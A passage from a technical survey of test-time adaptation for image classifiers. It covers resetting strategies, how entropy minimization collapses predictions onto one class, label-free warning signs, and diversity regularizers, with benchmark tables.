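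ETA and RDumb use the same learner, so comparing their rows isolates the effect of resetting. On the medium stream, resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. The table has no row for Tent with resets, so we can't tell from it how much of RDumb's advantage over Tent would remain if Tent were reset too.

CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every update, so each weight is reset about once in 1,000 updates, as often as with RDumb. It still performed worse than the source model. This may be because CoTTA never resets all the weights at once, though the cause could also be that it updates the whole network or uses a different loss.

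Resets do little harm here because ETA adapts quickly. On the four held-out corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. With a reset every 1,000 updates, the model therefore needs about a fifth of each interval to return to its best accuracy. Press and colleagues chose the interval using labeled data from the held-out corruptions.

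| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Between 500 and 2,000 updates the choice hardly matters. Resetting too often costs more than resetting somewhat late.

RDumb outperforms EATA by a small margin with ResNet-50 on the easy and hard streams, but by a large margin with ViT-Base. On the medium stream, ViT-Base's accuracy was 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. On the hard stream, the figures were 22.0%, 8.6% and 23.8%. EATA penalizes drift from the source parameters, but doubling the weight of this penalty lowered ViT-Base's accuracy on the medium stream from 38.5% to 16.5%.

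Resets don't guarantee that a model stays above its source accuracy. On the hard stream, a Swin transformer's accuracy fell from 9.3% without adaptation to 8.0% with RDumb. If the first few hundred updates already do harm, the harm starts again after each reset. EATA also beat RDumb on four of the nine networks on that stream.

### Why short streams hide the decline

In the usual ImageNet-C test, as Press and colleagues point out, researchers adapt to each corruption and severity separately, starting from the source model each time. Tent therefore makes 782 updates between resets, which is close to the best interval in the table above. Its 44.0% error is a result for online use with regular resets, so it doesn't show how Tent would perform if it kept adapting for another million images without a reset.

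Joining the corruptions into one stream makes collapse easier to detect, but 750,000 images can still be too few to reveal it. On a stream of that length, ETA had a mean accuracy of 43.8% and looked more stable than EATA, which had 41.8%. EATA on ViT-Base reached 44.4%, above the source model's 40.1%. On the medium CCC stream, however, both ETA and EATA on ViT-Base fell below the source model. The joined corruptions also differ in difficulty, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that a harder corruption has begun. CCC avoids this by holding the difficulty constant. The August 2026 study that saw no collapse used 256 batches.

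Whether Tent collapses depends on more than how long it runs. Press and colleagues also ran it on an endless sequence of CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and it hadn't collapsed after 100 million images. Stability on ten classes of small images is therefore weak evidence that a system with a thousand classes will be stable.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) found the same late decline in methods that many researchers considered safe. In these methods, a student network learns from the predictions of a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The study tested CoTTA's loss in isolation on ImageNet-C. With the usual moving teacher, the student's mean accuracy was 27.3% over the standard sequence but 7.9% when the sequence repeated 20 times, compared with 18.0% for the source model.

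Their explanation follows from the averaging. If the teacher keeps a fraction β of its old weights at each update, the source weights' share after n updates is βⁿ. With the common value of 0.999, this share is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of earlier students, and it passes their errors on to the next one. With a β of 0.9999, the same decline takes ten times as many updates. In their tests of CoTTA, that slower teacher did better than a fixed one over 20 repetitions but much worse by 100.

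Setting β to 1 fixes the teacher's weights at their source values, though the teacher still recomputes its normalization statistics on each batch. The student then reached 28.8% over one sequence and 31.3% over 20. An operator who can run two networks could use this method instead of resetting, but Tent has no teacher, so its loss would have to be replaced too.

### Resets that depend on the predictions

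*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) objects to RDumb on two grounds. A full reset discards everything the model has learned, so accuracy drops after each reset and takes a while to recover. The operator also has to choose the reset interval in advance, although real shifts follow no schedule.

Their best evidence for the first objection comes from a test in which the same conditions recur. They repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, using ROID, a learner that already mixes some of the source weights back in as it adapts.

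| Resets with ROID | Accuracy, first visit | Accuracy, twentieth visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Full, at a fixed interval | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| Partial, when predictions concentrate | 35.7% | 43.0% |

With full resets, the model gained almost nothing from having met the same corruptions 19 times before.

The last row is Lim and colleagues' own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR). For each batch it averages the logits over the images, applies the softmax to get one set of probabilities p(c), and computes

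C = Σ p(c) ln p(c).

C is the negative entropy of the combined prediction. For a thousand classes, it ranges from −6.91, when the batch's predictions are spread evenly over the classes, to 0, when all the probability is on one class. ASR compares C with a running average of its earlier values and resets the model when C is higher. After a reset, the running average restarts from a high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can occur.

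ASR resets only some of the layers, starting at the output, where the method assumes that damage from wrong labels begins. The share of layers is

r = r₀ + λ (C − average C),

up to a maximum of 1, so a sharper concentration of the predictions leads to a larger reset. With 15 layers and a share of 0.5, it resets the last eight. A penalty then draws parameters that mattered earlier back toward their previous adapted values. ASR also compares the current model's labels with the source model's on every batch, and strengthens the penalty when they disagree more often.

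Lim and colleagues tested the method on CCC. With ETA as the learner, it gave the following mean accuracies.

| Network and resets | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-50, ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ViT-Base, no adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
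| ViT-Base, no resets | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| ViT-Base, RDumb | 60.0% | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-Base, ASR | 60.6% | 51.6% | 24.5% |

ASR's large gain is on the hard stream with ResNet-50. On the transformer, it is only about a point better than RDumb, and most of the benefit comes from resetting at all. RDumb's results on ResNet-50 closely match those of Press and colleagues, but ETA without resets has a mean accuracy of 19.0% on the medium stream here and 1.1% in their results. When a model breaks down partway through a stream, its mean accuracy depends heavily on when it breaks down.

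The second objection, about choosing the interval, applies partly to ASR too, because ASR has several preset constants, which Lim and colleagues chose on part of a held-out hard stream from CCC. ASR is also sensitive to the choice of measure. Averaging the probabilities instead of the logits cut accuracy on the hard stream to 0.69%. Averaging the logits reacts more strongly to very confident predictions, which Lim and colleagues regard as the main cause of collapse. For example, if one image has logits of 6 for car and 0 for bus, and two others have 0 for car and 1 for bus, the average probability of car is 0.51, while the softmax of the average logits gives car 0.79.

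They also tested the timing and the partial reset separately, using ROID on one version of each stream. On the hard stream, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.2% when a fixed interval replaced the adaptive timing, and to 16.0% when full resets replaced partial ones. But the fixed interval was 20,000 updates, 20 times RDumb's, so this comparison probably overstates the value of adaptive timing. A better test varied the length of each corruption at random among 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 batches. On the hard stream, RDumb lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%. With ETA, which has no other protection, RDumb raised accuracy from 1.8% to 11.9%.

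Any trigger of this kind can fire on a real run of similar images when the model isn't failing. ASR's running average adjusts to a constant class imbalance, but not to a sudden burst of similar images. In one experiment, Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold, which caused more unnecessary resets, and accuracy improved. An operator who can't tell whether the model is failing may therefore do better to reset, at least when the reset is partial and loses little.

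Some other signals for resetting come too late. Press and colleagues found that the scales and shifts grow steadily under entropy minimization, but the growth becomes obvious only after accuracy has collapsed. SAR resets when the model's confidence becomes extreme. In Lim and colleagues' runs, SAR's accuracy stayed above the source model's on all three streams, at 37.9%, 22.3% and 2.0%, but well below that of ETA reset at RDumb's fixed interval.

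### Inputs from different users

An online model learns from everyone who sends it data, so one user's inputs can change another user's predictions. This can happen by accident, as when adapting to pictures of places severely reduced CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Cong and colleagues showed that an attacker who can only submit inputs can also deliberately degrade later predictions for other users. Tent was among the vulnerable methods, and none of the four defenses they tried was effective.

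Resetting limits how long such an influence lasts. With 1,000 batches of 64 images between resets, a harmful input can affect at most the rest of those 64,000 images, but an attacker can send more harmful inputs after the reset. A partial reset protects less than a full one because the layers that keep their adapted values also keep the influence of earlier users' inputs. With batch normalization, images in the same batch directly affect one another's predictions even if the model is fully reset after every batch, because they share normalization statistics.

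A more direct remedy is to keep each user's updates separate. The scales and shifts of ResNet-50 take up only 0.2 MB, so an operator could store a set for each user and fill each batch with one user's images. Each set would then be updated on a shorter stream of images.

Resetting only partly protects privacy. It removes the influence of past inputs from the model in use, but not from predictions already returned or from saved copies of the parameters. The differentially private updates of Li and colleagues limit what those predictions and copies can reveal. With gradients clipped to length C, replacing one image with another changes the sum of the gradients over the batch by at most 2C. The added noise has a standard deviation of σC, so the strength of the guarantee depends only on the ratio of the maximum change to the noise, 2/σ.

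Each image contributes to only one update. Later updates start from parameters that already contain the noise, so they reveal nothing more about that image. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as the stream gets longer, even without resets. But it applies to each image separately, so it gives less protection to a person who sends many images.

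## How predictions collapse onto one class

Single-class collapse, in which nearly every input receives the same confident label, is the worst way a model's predictions can go wrong over a long stream. Entropy minimization can cause this collapse because fully confident predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible loss, even when they are all for the same class. A full or partial reset limits the damage when predictions go wrong.

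### Why shared parameters do not prevent it

Wang and colleagues try to prevent trivial solutions by using the same scales and shifts for all images in a batch. But shared parameters can easily give every image the same label, because doing so requires no information about the individual images.

In the worked example of the update, the last normalization layer has one channel with output y = γx̂ + β, and the logits for car, bus and truck are 2y, y and 0. Setting γ to 0 and β to 5 makes the logits 10, 5 and 0 for every image, so the probability of car is always 0.993 and the entropy is 0.04. The same can happen in a vision transformer whose last normalization layer feeds the classifier directly. Setting that layer's scales to zero removes the image's influence on the logits, and large enough shifts make the resulting constant prediction as confident as desired.

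Sharing parameters still has some effect, including across batches. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) ran Tent on ViT-Base with ImageNet-C images, both in batches of 64 and one at a time. With one image per batch, no other image in the batch can counteract the trivial solution, but accuracy rose from 39.8% to 51.7%, close to the 51.9% reached with batches of 64. Successive images update the same parameters, so their updates can cancel over time, unless most of them favor the same class.

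### The feedback from a skewed start

Nielen and colleagues argue that collapse begins before the first update. A distribution shift moves the features of some classes across the classifier's decision boundary, so the source model already predicts some classes too often. Tent freezes the classifier, so the boundary stays fixed, and entropy minimization moves features away from it on both sides. Images that have crossed the boundary move further into the wrong class. Because similar images receive similar gradients, these updates also move others that are still near the boundary toward the wrong class. The next update then starts from more skewed predictions.

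To test this, the researchers counted predicted labels before and after adaptation on a fifth of the data, which they had not used for the updates. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalization, so recomputed statistics could not affect the counts. For the medical cases, they trained the network to detect tumors in tissue images from hospital 2 and adapted it to images from another hospital. The table shows the class with the largest share of predictions after adaptation for the two ImageNet-C cases, and the "normal" class for the others.

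| Test data | Class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, the source model predicted a tumor for 15.0% of the images, although 50.4% contained one, so it must have missed at least 70% of the tumors. After adaptation, it missed all of them. In fog, a quarter of the pictures received the label "geyser". Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog looks enough like geyser steam to shift many predictions toward that class.

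At hospital 4, however, entropy minimization reduced the skew, so their statement that it amplifies an existing bias does not always hold. A small example shows how the same loss can correct a moderate skew and amplify a large one.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, car and bus, and let z be the logit for car minus the logit for bus. On clear images, every car has z = 2 and every bus has z = −2, and the two are equally common. Fog adds the same constant to every z. The only trained parameter is a shift that is also added to every z. Each image pushes this shift by p(1 − p)z, where p is the probability of car and a positive push favors car.

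| Added by fog | z of cars | z of buses | Push from a car | Push from a bus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.210 | −0.210 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.136 | −0.197 | −0.061 |
| 1.7 | 3.7 | −0.3 | 0.087 | −0.073 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.149 |

When fog adds 1, the model's predictions for cars are so confident that the cars push the shift only a little, and the buses, whose predictions are less confident, move it back toward its correct value. When fog adds 1.7, the buses are so close to the boundary that their push is weaker than the cars' push. Every label is still correct at this point, but descent now moves the buses toward the boundary. Once they cross it, both groups push toward car and nothing opposes the collapse. The change from recovery to collapse occurs when fog adds about 1.6.

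The tipping point depends on how confident the model is initially. If cars and buses start at z = 1 and −1, where the leading class has a probability of 0.73, even a small skew grows. With an addition of 0.2, the push from a car is 0.213 and the push from a bus is −0.171. The car's push is larger because the push increases with confidence until the probability reaches 0.82. Real networks also train scales, which can move the two groups apart, so these exact thresholds don't apply to them.

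Nielen and colleagues call the initial skew the root cause of collapse. Their best support is that the collapses between hospitals disappeared when they gave each predicted class equal weight in the loss, a remedy that belongs with the diversity regularizers. This establishes that the skewed updates are necessary for these collapses. The evidence about where the skew comes from is weaker, because the four cases in the table also differ in the severity of the shift, and the support for merging classes consists of two-dimensional feature plots.

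The hospital results also show how an average can hide collapse. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the network's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two classes, from 87.4% to 87.9%. But on a substantial fraction of the pairs, balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, the value for a model that gives every image the same label.

### A lower bound on the dominant class's probability

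Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, derived a bound that connects low entropy to collapse. Consider one prediction with probabilities p(c), and let m be the largest of them. Since ln p(c) is at most ln m for every class,

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) ≥ −ln m, and therefore m ≥ exp(−H).

Now suppose that every image in a batch ranks the same class k first. Then m is the probability of k for each image, and the average probability of k is at least the average of exp(−H) over the batch. Because the exponential function is convex, that average is at least the exponential of the average:

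average p(k) ≥ exp(−mean entropy).

The bound is 0.607 at a mean entropy of 0.5, 0.905 at 0.1, and 0.990 at 0.01. As the loss approaches zero, the probability of class k approaches 1.

This condition is very strong, however. If the model ranks class k first for every image, the predicted labels have already collapsed onto k, and the bound describes how the probabilities then collapse onto k too. If the model ranks different classes first for different images in a batch, it can reach a low entropy without any class dominating.

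Kang and Guo give a reason why a batch might meet the condition. They studied CLIP and similar image-text models and found that corruption moves the image vectors closer together. Suppose all vectors in a batch have length 1 and lie within a distance ε of one direction. Let k be the class whose text vector is most similar to that direction, and let ρ be its lead in similarity over the runner-up. For K classes and a softmax temperature τ,

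average p(k) ≥ 1 − (K − 1) exp[−(ρ − 2ε)/τ],

provided that ρ is greater than 2ε. Moving an image vector by ε changes each similarity by at most ε, so the lead of k shrinks by at most 2ε and k stays first for every image.

Their own measurements suggest this condition seldom holds before adaptation. Gaussian noise raised the mean cosine similarity between CLIP's image vectors from 0.79 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10-C. A mean of 0.92 implies a typical distance of about 0.29 from the average direction, so k would need a lead of more than 0.57. If batches met the condition, CLIP would also give every image in a batch the same label and be right about a tenth of the time, but its accuracy under noise averaged 44.7%. The proposition describes a limit that the features approach. At realistic severities, compression skews predictions only partly, and the updates then have to enlarge the skew.

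#### Steps on the logits and steps on shared parameters

For this second stage, Kang and Guo use a lemma that entropy descent preserves the top class. The lemma follows from the gradient derived earlier for Tent's update, where a step on a single image's logits always moves the leading class further ahead. They conclude that if k is the top class for every image in a batch, it will remain so.

Tent, however, updates scales and shifts that affect all images at once, rather than the logits directly, so an image's leading class can change. At hospital 5, the share of images predicted "normal" rose from 85% to 100% during adaptation, so 15% of the images changed their leading class. If the lemma applied to Tent's actual updates, the predicted labels could never change, and a partial skew could never grow into a collapse.

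Shared parameters can also cause images with the same predicted class to end up with different ones. Let z again be the car logit minus the bus logit, with z = 1 + γx̂ and γ = 0.5. An image with x̂ = 2 has z = 2, and another with x̂ = −1 has z = 0.5, so both have the label "car". The first image pushes γ up by 0.420 and the second pushes it down by 0.118, so descent increases γ. Once γ exceeds 1, the second image's label changes to "bus". The bound and the lemma therefore don't prove that Tent must collapse from a skewed start, but they explain why little prevents collapse when a batch's predictions are nearly identical. When all predictions are the same, Kang and Guo prove that every minimum of the entropy puts all the probability on one class.

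### Equally confident, opposite labelings

Entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on which class each one belongs to. A prediction of 0.9 for car and 0.1 for bus has an entropy of 0.325, and so does the reverse. If a model swapped the two labels on every picture, its loss would stay the same, but an accuracy of 90% would fall to 10%.

A model can label two images as car or bus with complete certainty in four ways: both cars, both buses, or one of each in either order. All four labelings have zero entropy. With B images and K classes, there are K^B such labelings, and only K of them give every image the same label. Complete collapse therefore has the same loss as a completely certain, correct labeling. Which labeling the model approaches depends on its initial predictions, what the scales and shifts can change, and the order of the updates.

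Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* that the final entropy determines little. They ran DeYO, one of Tent's successors, five times on severe zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed.

| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
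| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

Across the runs, the entropies differ by 0.008 and the accuracies by more than 12 points. The run with the lowest entropy was fourth in accuracy. The adapted parameters ended on average 0.51 apart and about 0.92 from the source parameters. None of these runs collapsed onto one class, and DeYO selects its inputs whereas Tent uses all of them, so the size of the spread may differ for Tent. The symmetry still applies fully to Tent, because its loss is entropy alone.

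### Decay to uninformative outputs

Some papers use "collapse" for a different failure, in which the model's outputs shrink to zero and every class becomes equally likely. The predictions then have maximum entropy, whereas in single-class collapse they have minimum entropy. Rusak and colleagues analyzed this failure using a linear network, two classes and two data points.

Their loss compares the predictions of a student network with those of a teacher. Each has a temperature, τ(s) for the student and τ(t) for the teacher, which divides the logit before the softmax. In entropy minimization the two networks are the same and usually both temperatures are 1. In pseudo-labeling the gradient doesn't pass through the teacher. Rusak and colleagues proved that the outputs don't decay to zero if

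- τ(s) > τ(t)/2 for entropy minimization
- τ(s) > τ(t) for pseudo-labeling.

A single data point is enough to see where the factor of 2 comes from. For a small output z, the entropy-type loss is approximately

ln 2 + [z² / 8τ(s)²] × [1 − 2τ(s)/τ(t)].

If τ(s) is greater than half of τ(t), the last bracket is negative, so the loss falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. With both temperatures at 1, the loss is ln 2 − z²/8, and gradient descent moves away from the uninformative output at z = 0.

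Rusak and colleagues also varied the temperatures on corrupted CIFAR images, and adaptation helped or harmed in roughly the regions that the two-point model predicts. They conclude that entropy minimization with standard temperatures is stable, but this stability rules out only decay to zero. A model can still move both data points away from zero in the same direction and give them the same label, which satisfies the proposition but is a single-class collapse.

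### Conditions that make collapse likely

A high learning rate and a long run both let the feedback build up further. Rusak and colleagues identify the learning rate and the number of passes as the most critical settings. In the survey by Wang, Luo and colleagues, reducing the learning rate tenfold changed the effect of adaptation on a vision transformer from harmful to helpful. Accuracy also falls on long streams without resets.

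Poor initial predictions are another risk factor. With CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, Kang and Guo found that Tent lowered average accuracy under noise from 44.7% to 24.0%, but raised it on the weather corruptions from 76.5% to 84.8%. They counted a run as collapsed if it assigned more than half of the stream to one class. Tent collapsed on at least some corruptions with six of their seven image-text models. The table gives each model's averages over the corruptions on which it collapsed. The true share of every class is 10%.

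| Image-text model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with Tent | Share of most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 43.7% | 23.1% | 80.1% |
| SigLIP | 40.6% | 26.4% | 76.9% |
| EVA-CLIP | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.7% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 58.8% | 31.4% | 72.8% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 35.1% | 12.1% | 95.8% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 42.5% | 13.0% | 94.6% |

EVA-CLIP collapsed on corruptions where it had classified almost three quarters of the images correctly before adaptation, so high initial accuracy does not rule out collapse. MetaCLIP, the seventh model, never collapsed, and Tent raised its average accuracy from 75.9% to 84.5%. Kang and Guo used published settings without tuning them for each model, and a smaller learning rate might have prevented some collapses.

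The evidence on skewed batches differs by normalization layer. Niu and colleagues note that batch statistics become biased when a few classes fill the batch. If every picture shows a bus, for example, batch normalization subtracts the average response of the channels that detect buses, which removes part of the signal that identifies a bus. Networks with group or layer normalization avoid this problem. Nielen and colleagues tested Tent on two such networks, using ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and obtained the following accuracies.

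| Test stream | ResNet-50, group normalization | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 39.8% |
| One corruption at a time, classes shuffled | 32.2% | 51.9% |
| One corruption at a time, extreme class imbalance | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 32.1% | 33.1% |
| One image per batch | 30.8% | 51.7% |

Class imbalance lowered the ResNet's score by about 2 points and didn't lower the transformer's. Mixed corruptions lowered the transformer's score by almost 19 points, and results for the mixture varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Adapting on single images did little harm here, but Kim and colleagues saw error rates above 94% when they adapted a group-normalized ResNet with two images per batch. Differences in learning rate may explain the disagreement.

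### Warning signs without labels

The simplest warning sign is the count of predicted labels, which an operator can check before adapting by running the source model on a sample of the new data. In the two of Nielen and colleagues' four cases that collapsed, the source model already assigned 85.0% and 25.5% of its predictions to one class, far from that class's true share. Four cases can't establish a safe limit, and the comparison requires a rough idea of the true class frequencies, since a clinic that screens healthy people, for example, should expect mostly normal images.

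The entropy of the averaged prediction measures the spread over all classes in one number and is never lower than the mean entropy of the individual predictions. With ten classes and a mean entropy of 0.1, it can range from 0.1, when all images have the same prediction, to 2.30, when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. A value close to the mean entropy therefore indicates collapse, unless the images all belong to one class.

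Both measures need enough images. Kang and Guo note that an entropy estimated from a batch of B images can be too low by up to about (K − 1)/(2B) on average, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and 200 images, the formula gives a negligible 0.02. For 1,000 classes and 64 images, it gives 7.8, more than the largest possible entropy of 6.91, so an operator can learn almost nothing about the balance of classes from a single batch. A running average of the counts over many batches avoids this but reacts more slowly.

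Niu and colleagues tracked the gradient norm in the group-normalized ResNet-50 under the same Gaussian noise, where Tent collapsed at severity 5 but worked at severity 3. At severity 5, the norm rose sharply as the collapse began and then dropped to almost zero, while at severity 3 it stayed within a steady range. The drop is expected because the gradient of the entropy vanishes when predictions become certain. Further updates therefore barely change a collapsed model, and it is unlikely to recover without a reset. A small gradient alone doesn't show that a model has collapsed, because a model that has become confident and correct has one too.

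They also measured how much the features favor particular classes. For each batch, they averaged the feature vectors, passed the average through the classifier and computed

inequity = ln K − H(prediction for the average feature).

Inequity is zero when the average feature gives every class the same probability. A second measure, redundancy, rises when different feature dimensions vary together. Both were higher at severity 5 than at severity 3 before adaptation started. Inequity then grew at an increasing rate during the early updates, while redundancy stayed level until it jumped at the collapse. Inequity is therefore the more useful early warning, although these curves come from one type of corruption, and the normal level for another network would have to be measured first.

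Tent lowers mean entropy by design, and the entropy falls whether predictions are moving toward the correct labels or toward a single wrong one, so a drop does not show that adaptation is working. SAR even treats an extremely low running average of the entropy as evidence of collapse and responds by restoring the source parameters. Average accuracy over a stream can also look acceptable after the model has failed, because it includes the early batches. Nielen and colleagues therefore scored the medical models in their final state, on images not used in the updates. An operator without labels can do something similar by keeping a fixed set of recent inputs and comparing how many the model assigns to each class before and after a series of updates.

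## Regularizers that keep predictions diverse

The most common remedy for single-class collapse is a diversity term, which lowers the loss when a batch's predictions cover many classes. It works well on balanced benchmark data but assumes that all classes are about equally common. Several newer methods relax or avoid this assumption.

### Information maximization

Let p̄ be the average of the class probabilities over all images in a batch. The information-maximization loss is

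L = (mean entropy of the single predictions) − H(p̄).

The first part is Tent's loss, and the second is the diversity term, which is largest when the averaged prediction gives every class equal probability.

The difference H(p̄) − (mean entropy) is the mutual information between image and label, so minimizing L maximizes it. If we pick an image at random from the batch and draw a label from its predicted probabilities, the label's entropy is H(p̄) until we learn which image we picked. Learning this reduces the entropy, on average, to the mean entropy, which is the first part of the loss. The mutual information is the size of this average reduction. Its value is exact for the batch and an estimate for the stream the batch came from.

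Four images and two classes, car and bus, are enough to see the effect.

| Probability of car for the four images | Mean entropy | H(p̄) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.562 | −0.562 |

Tent's loss is zero for both the even split in the first row and the collapse in the second. The diversity term makes the loss for the even split lower by ln 2, or 0.693. But it can't identify the correct split, because all six ways of labeling two images as cars and two as buses have the same loss. If three of the images show cars, the correct labels in the last row have a higher loss than an even split with one error.

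With two classes, the effect on the gradient is simple. Let z be an image's car logit minus its bus logit, p its probability of car, and z̄ = ln[p̄ / (1 − p̄)], where p̄ is now the average probability of car. Under Tent, each image pushes a shared shift toward car by p(1 − p)z. With the diversity term, the push becomes

p(1 − p)(z − z̄).

An image now pushes the model toward predicting "car" only if its own prediction favors car more than the batch average does. In the earlier fog example, cars had z = 2 and buses had z = −2 in clear weather, and fog added the same constant to both. A positive sum below means that the model moves toward calling every image a car.

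| Added by fog | Sum of pushes with Tent | Sum with the diversity term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.061 | −0.170 |
| 1.7 | 0.014 | −0.214 |
| 2.4 | 0.149 | −0.190 |

At 2.4 the source model labels every image a car, and Tent makes this worse. With the diversity term, the bus images move the shift back because they look less like cars than the average image does.

### From clustering to adaptation without source data

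Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, brought this loss to adaptation without source data in their method SHOT. They credit the loss to earlier work, including a 2010 paper by Krause, Perona and Gomes on discriminative clustering, which trains a classifier to divide unlabeled data into groups. Without a diversity term, the classifier could put everything into one group, because clustering uses no labels at any stage.

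SHOT freezes the final classifier and trains the rest of the network for up to 15 passes over the target data. Liang and colleagues tested the two parts of the loss separately on Office (31 classes of office objects), Office-Home (65 everyday objects in four styles) and VisDA-C, the benchmark with rendered source images. The table gives the accuracies.

| Loss | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
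| Source model | 79.3% | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy alone | 83.5% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and diversity term | 87.3% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Full SHOT | 88.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

On Office-Home, entropy minimization alone was less accurate than the source model, and adding the diversity term raised accuracy by 15 points. The full method also gives each image a pseudo-label. It averages the features of each predicted class and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average, which can correct images that the classifier puts on the wrong side of a boundary. The pseudo-labels added only another 1 to 3 points.

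These results don't transfer directly to Tent, because SHOT updates far more parameters and Liang and colleagues changed how they trained most of their source models. But Mummadi and colleagues later added a diversity term to Tent on VisDA-C, training only the scale and shift parameters for five passes, and accuracy rose from 46.1% to 81.8%. Wang and colleagues had concluded from the same benchmark that these parameters were not expressive enough for such a large domain shift. The two groups used different networks, but the missing diversity term may explain part of Tent's poor result in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

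### A running average and a gradient that does not fade

A single batch of 64 images can't show whether predictions are balanced over 1,000 classes. Mummadi and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the predictions,

p(t) = 0.9 p(t − 1) + 0.1 p̄,

and penalize its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from a chosen target. With a uniform target over K classes, the penalty is ln K − H(p(t)), the same diversity term apart from a constant. An operator who knows the true class frequencies can use them as the target instead.

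They combine this term with the two losses they designed to keep confident images useful. The gradient of the hard version has the same size for the leading class at any confidence. The soft version is

−Σ p(c) ln[p(c) / (1 − p(c))].

With two classes, its gradient is 0 when they are equally likely, 0.39 when the leading class has a probability of 0.6, and 1.01 when that probability is 0.999. By that point, the gradient of the entropy has fallen to 0.007. Neither version has a lower bound, so Mummadi and colleagues freeze the scales and shifts near the output (the last stage of ResNet-50), and the normalization there limits the size of the logits.

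They adapted ResNet-50 offline to each ImageNet-C corruption at the highest severity. The averages below follow from their accuracies on the 15 corruptions.

| Loss | After 1 pass | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| Tent with diversity term | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Hard loss with diversity term | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| Soft loss with diversity term | 51.9% | 53.1% |

Adding the diversity term raised Tent's accuracy by only about a point after one pass, but the gap grew to 8 points after five passes because plain Tent had declined. On the contrast corruption, plain Tent ended at 1.3%. The version with the term also fell, from 35.6% to 24.1%, so its decline was slower but didn't stop. This version also froze the top layers, so the term may not account for the whole gap.

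The new losses depend on the diversity term even more than Tent does. When Mummadi and colleagues removed the term, accuracy dropped to about 0% on some of the held-out corruptions. The stronger gradient also hurts accuracy on clean ImageNet images, which fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points with the new losses and by less with Tent.

#### The result on long streams

The soft loss did badly when Press and colleagues ran it on long streams without resets, even though it includes a diversity term. The table gives mean accuracies for ResNet-50 and, for the soft loss, the spread between runs. The first two streams join corruptions end to end, and the other three come from the CCC benchmark.

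| Stream | Source model | Tent | Soft loss with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 15.6% | 12.4% ± 7.7 |
| 3D Common Corruptions | 31.5% | 24.4% | 12.2% ± 7.7 |
| CCC, easy | 34.1% | 3.9% | 22.2% ± 18.4 |
| CCC, medium | 17.3% | 1.4% | 7.7% ± 9.0 |
| CCC, hard | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% ± 0.6 |

Models adapted with this loss did worse than the source model on all five streams. They did much better than Tent on the easy and medium CCC streams, but their results varied so widely that some runs must have stayed fairly accurate while others failed. One possible cause is that the diversity term constrains only how often the model predicts each class, so predictions can stay spread over a thousand classes while more and more of them become wrong. Class imbalance is an unlikely cause, since CCC samples its images from the whole ImageNet validation set. The training schedule may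 also have contributed, because Mummadi and colleagues lowered the learning rate over five passes through one corruption, and an endless stream has no fixed length over which to lower it.

### The premise of equal class frequencies

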